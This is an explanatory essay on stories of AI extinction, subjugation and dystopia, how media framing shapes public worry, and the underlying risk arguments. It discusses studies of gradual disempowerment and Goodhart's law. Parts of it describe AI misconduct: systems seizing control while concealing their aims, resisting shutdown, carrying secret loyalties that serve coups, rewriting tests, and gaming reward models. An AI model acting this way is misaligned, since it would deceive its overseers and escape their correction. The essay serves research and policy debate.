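# Stories of AI extinction, enslavement and dystopia, and their effect on public concern and policy

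## Background: AI catastrophe, narratives and frames

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things that otherwise require a mind, such as translating a letter, planning a route or writing a program. The name dates from 1955, but stories about thinking machines are much older. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a write-up of four expert workshops from 2017 and 2018, starts its history of them with the golden maidens who serve the god Hephaestus in Homer's *Iliad*. It also pairs the extreme hopes in modern portrayals with corresponding fears. The hope that machines will free people from work comes with the fear that they will make people obsolete, and the hope for powerful new defences comes with the fear that machines will enslave or destroy their makers.

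Such fears no longer come only from fiction. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the statement as a prominent expression of that view. To many people, the warning still sounds like science fiction. Most of the participants in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the dominant narratives about AI came from the imagination of science fiction authors rather than the state of the technology. If they are right, and if those narratives also shape what voters fear and what governments do, then AI policy is based partly on fiction, but both conditions need evidence.

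### Four terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition doesn't specify how the AI works or whether the change is good or bad. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects four earlier definitions and judges all of them somewhat ambiguous. One of them, Karnofsky's from 2016, compares the change to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nobody has settled how large a change must be to count as comparable.

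*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not superintelligent. Transformative AI need not be superintelligent either, because many systems of ordinary competence, used in every office and factory, might together transform an economy. Horowitz's 2018 definition, one of the four, reserves the word "transformative" for AI that stops short of superintelligence. Stories of a machine takeover usually need superintelligence or something near it, because the machine has to outwit the people who would switch it off.

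*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. For example, a company might reward a customer-service system for the number of complaints it closes, and the system might learn to close them without solving the customers' problems. That fault is a nuisance in customer service, but arguments about catastrophe start from the same kind of fault in a system that people can no longer correct.

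An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The second category includes futures in which people survive but can never recover their freedom or prospects. Disasters from which humanity could rebuild are not existential, however terrible they are. Misalignment could lead to an existential catastrophe, and so could people deliberately using AI for domination or mass killing.

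### Narratives and frames

A narrative is a factual or fictional account, with agents, events and an outcome, that explains what AI is and where it leads. The Royal Society counts science fiction, press coverage and scientists' public talks as AI narratives, and allows that each may be more or less plausible. One example is "engineers build a defence computer, it decides that humans are the enemy, and war follows." Another is "companies hurry to build a system they do not understand, and lose control of it."

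A frame is smaller than a narrative and needs no plot. It presents an issue in a way that makes some aspects prominent and leaves others out. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) lists four functions a frame can serve: defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgment and recommending a remedy. The phrase "AI arms race" serves three of these without describing any events or ending. It presents falling behind as the problem, a rival country as the cause and speed as the remedy. The same narrative can also be framed in different ways. One person telling the lost-control story might emphasize greedy companies, while another might emphasize a hard technical problem that honest engineers have not solved, and their listeners may want different laws as a result.

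Researchers do not always distinguish "narrative" from "frame". Hoes and Gilardi use "narrative" for sets of headlines that stress one kind of AI risk, which is close to what Entman means by a frame. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar argue that their field applies "framing" to so many media effects that the term explains little. A claim that "the Terminator framing" drives public fear can therefore mean several things, and evidence for one of them may not support the others.

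### Ways a story can change an opinion

Someone asked how likely AI is to turn on people can easily picture a metal skeleton with a gun, but not a faulty benefits calculation, though such errors have hurt real claimants. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, found that people judge how frequent or probable an event is by how easily instances come to mind. This often works, because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an instance memorable. Read the Sequences' *Availability* describes a well-known 1978 study in which subjects thought accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, when disease in fact caused about sixteen times as many.

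The press keeps the Terminator's metal skeleton easy to recall. According to the Royal Society's write-up, many British news outlets favour images of the Terminator when they discuss AI safety. However, Tversky and Kahneman studied classes of words, combinations and repeated events, so their work does not by itself show that an invented event affects a person's estimate of likelihood as a real one does.

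Cultivation works more slowly, over years of exposure rather than through a single programme. Gerbner and his colleagues, who began this work in the 1970s, treated television as a centralised system of storytelling and studied what it contributes to viewers' picture of social reality. According to the textbook A First Look, heavy viewers believe that 5% of society works in law enforcement, while light viewers believe that 1% does. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that someone who grew up with the Terminator films, which began in 1984, may assume that a clever machine will want power, and may be unable to say where the idea came from. Films about AI do seem to repeat themselves in the way the theory requires. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which a researcher presented at the Royal Society's workshops, found that control and its loss were a recurring motif in these films.

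I would not lean hard on cultivation even so.

 

Researchers who pooled several decades of such studies found a small, steady correlation of about 0.1 between viewing and belief, which was stronger for overall viewing than for any particular genre. This is a problem for a theory about robot films, which are a small part of what anyone watches. It is also unclear whether viewing causes the beliefs. A First Look notes that fear of crime and heavy viewing can go together without one causing the other.

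Framing works through emphasis. Entman retells the standard demonstration, in which Kahneman and Tversky described a disease that would kill 600 people. Of the subjects told that one programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble, compared with 22% of those told that 400 would die under the same programme.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) examines how people frame AI, using newspaper articles, social media posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. It describes several debates, including whether AI is a passive tool or a humanlike "digital mind" and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. Whether people see AI as a tool or a mind affects how they assign blame. If an AI system deletes a hospital's records, people who think of it as a tool will ask who was operating it, while people who think of it as a mind will ask what it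 was trying to do.

Entman cautions that, in any study of texts, finding a frame in an article does not guarantee that it influenced anyone who read it. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, also caution that many supposed framing experiments change a message's content as well as its presentation, and so measure ordinary persuasion. By that standard, headlines about extinction and headlines about biased software are different messages rather than two frames of one message.

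The news can also move an issue up the public's list of worries without changing anyone's view of it. This is called agenda-setting, and the issue's rank on that list is its salience. (Entman uses "salience" differently, to mean how prominent a piece of information is to its audience.) A month of front pages about AI and extinction might lift AI above housing in a survey of national problems, even if no reader came to think extinction more likely. Voters might then start to judge politicians by their handling of AI, which Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke (2016) call priming in *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing*.

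The founding study of agenda-setting is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, to name the key issues. They then compared the answers with the coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts. The correlation between the media's emphasis on issues and the voters' was 0.967. McCombs and Shaw said this did not prove agenda-setting, because they had compared voters as a group with the media as a group and had not traced any one person's reading to that person's priorities. They still found it easier to believe that voters had followed the media than the reverse, since none of the nine outlets originated in Chapel Hill.

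Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish agenda-setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it. They suspect that mere exposure may be enough for agenda-setting, while framing requires the audience to pay more attention. Someone who scrolls past twenty headlines about AI doom may come to rank AI as a more important issue and still have no opinion on what the danger is.

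### The chain from story to policy

The claim that stories of catastrophe shape AI policy combines several claims. Someone imagines an outcome, such as extinction, and tells a story about it. The news spreads the story, people come to believe it, some of them act, and governments respond. Each step needs its own kind of evidence.

| Step | What would show that it holds |
|---|---|
| Outcome to story | Close comparison of films, parables and slogans with the outcomes that researchers actually argue for |
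| Story to news | Counts of coverage over time, including the images and comparisons that journalists choose |
| News to belief | Experiments that show the material to people at random, or surveys that follow the same people for years |
| Belief to action | Records of what people do after a change of belief: petitions, donations, votes, choice of work |
| Action to policy | Drafts, hearings and votes that shift after public pressure, with rival explanations ruled out |

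The steps do not always run in this order. Policymakers watch films themselves, and according to the Royal Society's write-up, they may respond to a narrative either because it resonates with the public or because it has influenced them directly. That account is based on workshop discussion, not on a measured effect. The public can also influence the press. Scheufele and Tewksbury describe research by Zhou and Moy in which the public's framing of an issue substantially influenced the news about it. Expert warnings and fiction also mix. When Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote about the stakes of AI in *The Independent* in 2014, the headline was about the film *Transcendence*.

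The most careless claims concern the step from news to belief, and they usually rest on a poll. Suppose 60% of a country says that AI might wipe out humanity. Films may have given people the idea, but people who already distrust technology may also seek out such films. Respondents may have heard an argument and found it convincing, or the question itself may have prompted the worry. Entman cites a case in which most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the survey question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. *Scary Robots*, a study of the British public, examined how far people subscribe to utopian and dystopian narratives about AI. Agreement with a narrative is worth measuring, but it does not show where the agreement came from. A stated probability of catastrophe, often called p(doom), also does not show how salient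 the issue is to a person, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still base their vote on rents.

Surveying people before and after an event is better than surveying them once, because it can detect a change of mind on the day. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of this kind, which asked the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 about perceived risk, confidence and priority. The results are weak evidence about the general public, because people who attend a talk about AI and extinction are unusual. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked the same questions twice.

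Random assignment deals with most of these problems, because prior fears and film habits should balance out across the groups. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, Hoes and Gilardi showed some people five headlines about existential risk, others headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group no headlines. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the evidence was weaker and did not hold up after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. These results are good evidence that news can change beliefs a little, but they don't show how long the change lasts or what effect a lifetime of films has.

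Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments between February and June 2024. As of late 2026, company leaders themselves warn of catastrophe, and AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, have caused real security incidents. A person who tells a pollster this autumn that AI frightens them may be reacting to the news without ever having seen a film about AI, or the news may have brought such a film to mind. A survey that measures only how worried people are can't distinguish between these cases.

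## The outcomes people have in mind: extinction, subjugation and lasting dystopia

A person who tells a pollster that AI frightens them may be picturing human extinction, enslavement by machines or a government that nobody can vote out. Researchers who warn of catastrophe also differ in which outcome they mean. The difference matters because a precaution against one outcome can make another more likely. If governments confined the most capable AI to a single guarded project, they might keep it from escaping, but they would also give the people who run the project a great deal of power.

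### What makes a catastrophe existential

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Kasirzadeh deliberately refers to humanity rather than to all intelligent life. The difference would matter if people died out and left behind machines that lived well. Intelligent life from Earth would then continue, and Bostrom's wording leaves open whether that would be a catastrophe.

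Both philosophers consider what people could still have become, as well as who is alive. Suppose eight billion people survive under an AI system that feeds them, forbids them to govern themselves and has made itself impossible to remove. No later generation will be able to repeal an unjust law or found a different kind of society, and over thousands of years that closes off much of what extinction would. This is why permanent subjugation belongs in the same class as extinction. A machine tyranny that fell after thirty years would not, because it would not be permanent.

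Four outcomes recur in the warnings:

| Outcome | Who acts | What happens to people | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An AI system, or people who use one to kill | Everyone dies | No |
| Subjugation | An AI system strong enough to enforce its rule | They live, but the system rules, confines or uses them | Only if the system fails or relents |
| Lasting dystopia under human rulers | A small group that controls AI | Most people lose their political freedom | Perhaps, if the rulers fall out or lose control of their machines |
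| Gradual disempowerment | Companies, governments and consumers, each for ordinary reasons | They lose influence, possibly while growing richer | Early on, yes; it gets harder with each step |

### Extinction

The usual account of extinction begins with a superintelligent system that has the wrong goal. Kasirzadeh describes two ideas behind this account. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a highly intelligent system could still pursue a harmful one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maximizer kills people for these instrumental reasons. In this account, before the system causes extinction, it acquires computing power, uses it to acquire more, and becomes increasingly hard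 for outsiders to stop.

A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, since even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

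The team concluded that even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive. People live too far apart, the fires would throw up less ash than the meteor that ended the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Disease could come closer to causing extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would be enough to cause extinction, and people make a greater mass of plastic than that each year.

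Vermeer says that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved (chemical plants, for example), persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. He thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally, but that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. He also opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits.

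The team could not rule out two of the three routes, which counts against its hypothesis. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature on what might end humanity, similarly says that extinction may seem unlikely but that no one can rule it out.

Those who expect extinction think RAND tested the wrong thing. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It complained that the team had examined three known threats and had given no reason why an advanced AI would stop at those. Its main argument was that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. Conquerors seldom kill everybody. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. By the Observatory's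 arithmetic, the Dutch lost control after the deaths of about 0.01% of the population. An AI wouldn't need robots to begin with, because it could steal money and hire people.

The Rotterdam figure makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the soldiers who had died in the preceding days and the German army already in the country. Even so, the reply weakens one of Vermeer's four conditions, since a machine that had taken control could spend decades learning to run without people. It would still need physical systems and human helpers to take control, so those two conditions stand. One commenter on the reply objected that the Observatory had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone. That is a fair defence of RAND, but for anyone deciding how much to worry, the difficulty of taking control matters more than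 the difficulty of killing the last survivor.

### Subjugation, and whether a machine would want it

Scientists who assess these risks often speak of loss of control, which could lead to extinction or subjugation. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in *Science*, lists an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems among the risks and notes that there is no consensus on how to manage them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with little or no prospect of regaining control. The experts disagreed widely about how likely this is. In early 2026, they judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for it to happen.

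In a subjugation scenario, an AI system takes control of weapons, factories and communications, much as in the extinction scenario. It then governs people, confines them or puts them to work. It is unclear why a system with that much power would keep people alive.

Human slaveholders wanted labour, but a machine that could conquer the world would have little use for captive workers who need food, sleep and guards. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that owners can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, retrain it quickly and run it without rest. Farming people for energy, as the machines do in *The Matrix*, makes even less sense, because people consume more energy in food than they give back. Such a machine would have more use for the land and power that people use, which would give it a reason to remove people or push them aside.

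An AI system might still need people for a time. Until robots can mine ore, mend power lines and build chip factories, a system that killed its human workers would cut off its own supplies. The novelist Samuel Butler made a version of this argument in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he expected the machines to treat them kindly because machines depended on people to reproduce. He still urged his readers to destroy every machine. His reason for expecting kindness would no longer apply once machines could reproduce without people.

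A machine might also keep people because its goal is about them. A system told to keep humans safe cannot replace them with something more useful, and it might confine them to protect them. Permanent slavery for labour looks unlikely, but confinement by a machine with a fixed and faulty idea of human welfare is harder to dismiss.

### Human rulers with obedient machines

Humans have more obvious motives than AI systems do for ruling other humans, and an AI that did exactly what its owner said would help them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group might use AI to seize a state. Coups have always needed many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part. If AI systems do their work, the plotters no longer need to win them over.

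Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys and trusts. Or a handful of people at a leading company or in a government could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. They recommend rules against AI systems that serve one person's grip on power, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of the strongest capabilities. Wider sharing is in tension with the usual advice on preventing AI from escaping human control. Kasirzadeh, for example, thinks the danger from a superintelligence calls for centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

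A dictator who seizes a state can still lose power by dying, quarrelling with heirs or losing a war. Kulveit and colleagues explain why a regime with AI might outlast earlier ones. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff the police, and all governments have relied on their citizens for work, taxes and military service. Regimes that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. In a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, the rulers already depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with AI systems could depend on its citizens much less still, and ignore them much more easily. It could also predict unrest and stop it before a crowd gathered.

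This is a good reason to expect such a regime to last longer, but it doesn't show that the regime would be permanent, because a rival country could still bring it down. A tyranny in one country leaves most of humanity's prospects intact, however many lives it ruins. The loss would be existential only if the regime covered the world, or so much of it that no outsider could intervene. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) counts authoritarian lock-in, for instance under a stable global regime, among the catastrophes to avoid.

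### Catastrophe without a takeover

In the outcomes described so far, a person or a machine seizes power. Ord similarly describes catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system sets off an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or to a decline from which humanity can't recover. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions from many AI systems build up and weaken the institutions people rely on, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions may add up to irreversible harm.

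Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, whose figures are hypothetical and not forecasts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake video and tailored propaganda have made public argument nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals can use household devices to get into larger networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, riots follow, and people who no longer trust their governments refuse to cooperate with them. Countries are too busy with their own emergencies to respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh calls this the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its risks: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust,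 economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

One objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That explains why a collapse might spread, but not why people could never recover from it. According to RAND, even a few thousand survivors might be enough to restore the species. Her scenario therefore makes a good case for a global catastrophe, but a much weaker case for an existential one.

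Kasirzadeh uses the accumulative hypothesis to argue that harms such as biased software and mass surveillance should not be treated as separate from the risk of extinction, because they may build up into it. The public does seem to separate them. Hoes and Gilardi found that their respondents' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two distinct factors, though this does not show whether one kind of risk leads to the other. If Kasirzadeh is right, governments need a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do, in addition to central oversight of the most advanced AI.

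Kulveit and colleagues describe a quieter route that needs no crash, which they call gradual disempowerment. They ask why economies, cultures and states serve human wishes fairly well. One reason is that people deliberately influence these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they think, is that the systems can't run without people. A customer can get a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers find it worth their while to grow, ship and brew it, and can pay for it because somebody needs the customer's work too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

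If AI systems do people's work more cheaply, wages shrink and people lose power as consumers. Governments that draw their revenue from AI profits have less reason to listen to voters. As AI systems write more of the songs, news and advice, and people spend more of their time with AI companions, ideas can spread even if they don't benefit the people who hold them. Where markets or parties already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Society could drift away from what people want even if no AI system rebelled and each one did what its owner asked.

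Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice and stop this, because a company or country that holds back will lose ground to those that don't. They also argue that fixing a problem in one part of society can make things worse in another. For example, if the state pays everyone an income out of AI profits, nobody starves, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it for money, which gives it power over them.

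Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while they decide less and less. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure the basics. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, suppliers stop making goods for customers with no money, and the result may be extinction, even though nobody intended to kill anyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the process to a short chain, from capable AI to widespread use to lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It treats gradual and accumulative loss of control as one risk, even though Kasirzadeh's story ends in collapse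 and the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe might keep growing throughout.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, observes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a harder problem for Kasirzadeh, because a world of trade blocs, riots and failing power grids might be unable to keep building data centres. Kulveit and colleagues' account is weaker on ownership. People who hold shares in AI companies would keep an income and perhaps a say in what those companies do, as Kulveit and colleagues partly allow. Humanity as a whole might then keep its influence while most people lost theirs, which would look more like oligarchy than rule by nobody. It is also hard to know how far the process has gone. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring it by indicators such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate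 decisions that AI systems make, and they say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Cases that strain the categories

The physicist Max Tegmark describes a dozen possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), and several of them fall between the four outcomes. In his "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Kulveit and colleagues similarly compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Both scenarios are forms of subjugation, and both are existential catastrophes if they last. If the people in them were happy, someone who thinks that only well-being matters may see no catastrophe. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions still point to one, because the humans would have lost the power to become anything else.

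A benevolent machine ruler is harder to classify. Tegmark imagines an AI that runs society under strict rules, with everybody's knowledge and most people's approval. Kulveit and colleagues grant that a state run largely by AI systems could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. If citizens can dismiss the machine, they have delegated a job, as they do when they leave interest rates to a central bank. If they can't, they have lost control for good, and whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on how one interprets Bostrom's word "desirable". People who prize self-government will say that it does. Others would accept the loss of control in return for less crime, but they would be betting that the machine's goals for society will never need correcting.

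Another possible outcome is a simulated life that nobody notices. Kulveit and colleagues mention a mild form, in which necessities grow scarce while engaging virtual worlds full of AI characters are cheap, and people presumably enter them by choice. In the stronger form, people neither chose the simulation nor know they are in it. They would report nothing wrong, so whether they are subjugated depends on who could switch the simulation off rather than on whether they feel oppressed. It is less clear whether the loss would be existential. People inside might still govern themselves, make discoveries and raise children. In that case they would be unsafe and wouldn't know the truth about their situation, but they wouldn't obviously have lost their future.

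The last case is a surveillance state that eventually falls. If people recover their freedom after eighty years, the state was a dystopia but not a lasting one. Nobody living under it in its tenth year could have known that, so anyone who calls a regime permanent is making a forecast. The best support for that forecast is the argument that rulers with AI no longer need their subjects. In Tegmark's surveillance state, which he names after Orwell's *1984*, human rulers ban the kinds of research that could lead to superintelligence. When it falls, people get their freedom back, but researchers can also resume building machines that might kill or rule them.

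## Machines that pursue the wrong target: Goodhart's law and its stories

A machine can end up with the wrong goal by accident. People can seldom state what they want in a form that a machine can measure, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, a customer-service system that is meant to solve complaints may be measured by how many it closes, and so close them without solving them.

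### The law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Suppose a central bank notices that one measure of money moves with inflation, and starts to hold that measure down. Banks find ways of lending that the measure doesn't count, and it stops moving with inflation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities in 1997, gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

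Neither sentence says that chasing a measure makes things worse than leaving them alone. That depends on how the measure and the goal come apart. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal, so a top score is partly luck | A developer keeps the one answer in a thousand that a grading program likes best, and it is probably one that the program overrates |
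| Extremal | The proxy follows the goal in the normal range but not at the extremes | People watch more of what they enjoy, so a video service maximises viewing time and ends up with viewers who can't stop |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other | Good answers tend to be long, so a chatbot pads its answers |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the proxy | A coding agent rewrites the tests that its program has to pass |

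*Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant co-wrote, illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. It calls this variant the easiest to beat because a statistician can correct for it. Extremal failures are harder to foresee because a system may behave well in every small test, then change sharply once it is powerful enough to move outside the range those tests covered.

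The padded answers come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied what happens when a model trains too hard against an imperfect grader. The researchers did not expect to see the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, because their models were too weak to manipulate a grader, but they thought it entirely plausible that later models would be able to.

### When the score contains errors

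A small calculation shows why the regressional variant is usually mild. Suppose a company is choosing among many plans. Each plan has a true value V that nobody can see and a score P = V + E, where E is the error. V and E are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One plan scores 4. Because V and E vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score, so the plan's expected true value is 2. (The general formula is P × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).)

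The company will probably be disappointed, but it should still choose the plan, because a higher score always means a higher expected value. A score of 6, for example, would mean an expected value of 3. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses this kind of sum and finds only a very weak Goodhart's law when the error is normally distributed.

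Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. A distribution has heavy tails if enormous values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. If a program that grades plans occasionally malfunctions and adds an error of any size, perhaps ten points or ten million, the top-ranked plan is almost certainly the one with the largest error. Its expected true value is about 0, the same as for a plan picked at random.

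*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens as the required score rises without limit, if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with some heavy-tailed errors, the true value among the top plans even falls as the score rises.

Developers commonly train a chatbot against a reward model, a program that has learned to predict which answers people will rate highly. They also penalise the chatbot for drifting far from the way it wrote before, hoping to limit how much it can exploit the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty does not guarantee this. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can earn unlimited reward with almost no penalty by very rarely giving a wildly overrated answer, yet be no more useful than before the training. If the errors are light-tailed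 and independent of the answers' true value, training can raise the true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, in part by scoring 30,000 strings of random text. One plot was ambiguous, but overall the scores looked light-tailed. This is reassuring only about two fairly small models from before mid-2024. Kwa and colleagues warn that real errors are probably not independent of the true value, and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

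In the mathematics of "catastrophic Goodhart", the catastrophe is only that the training achieves nothing. A machine does harm only if pursuing the proxy uses up something people need.

### What the target leaves out

Suppose true value equals √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of two goods, so each extra unit of either good adds less value than the one before. The proxy counts only a. The two goods share a budget of 10, and people start out using 4 of it.

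| a | b | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first the machine spends the unused part of the budget on a, and both the proxy and the true value rise. Once a reaches 8, the budget is used up, and the machine can spend more on a only by taking from b. The proxy keeps rising, but the true value falls from 4.24 to 3.16. Anyone who judged the machine by its early results would have trusted it. Even its best result, 4.24, is below the 4.47 that the ideal split of 5 and 5 would give.

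Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more general result. In their model, a robot changes a world with several attributes that its owner cares about, but its target includes only some of them. The owner always prefers more of any attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The robot raises its target as far as it can. They show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the target is at its lowest possible level, as b is in the example.

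That need not be a disaster. In the example, b can't fall below 0, and the owner finishes slightly better off than at the start. The theorem's unlimited loss requires two more conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which can happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one of the missing attributes must be able to get bad enough to outweigh the gains. When both conditions hold, the owner's welfare eventually falls below any given level, however the robot goes about its work.

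Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they give the system a target made of revenue and engagement. As the system pursues this target, total value rises, levels off and then drops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every other pair of attributes as the target, and each eventually did harm.

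The model also includes two remedies. If the robot can leave the attributes missing from its target unchanged, any gain on the target is a real gain, though nobody knows how to make a machine avoid side effects on many things that no one has listed. The owner can instead revise the target at regular intervals to cover whatever matters most at the time. This reliably helps if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the owner to react.

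The theorem is therefore less alarming than it first sounds. It describes an owner who sets a target once and never changes it, and few companies do that. Anyone who predicts catastrophe on this basis has to explain why people would be unable to revise the target.

### From the monkey's paw to paperclips

Stories about machines or magic pursuing the wrong target are older than the theorems on the subject. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might do what its makers had asked for when they wanted something else, and he drew on two older tales. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. In Goethe's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a young magician enchants a broom to fetch water. His target is sensible, but the house floods because he doesn't know the word that stops the broom.

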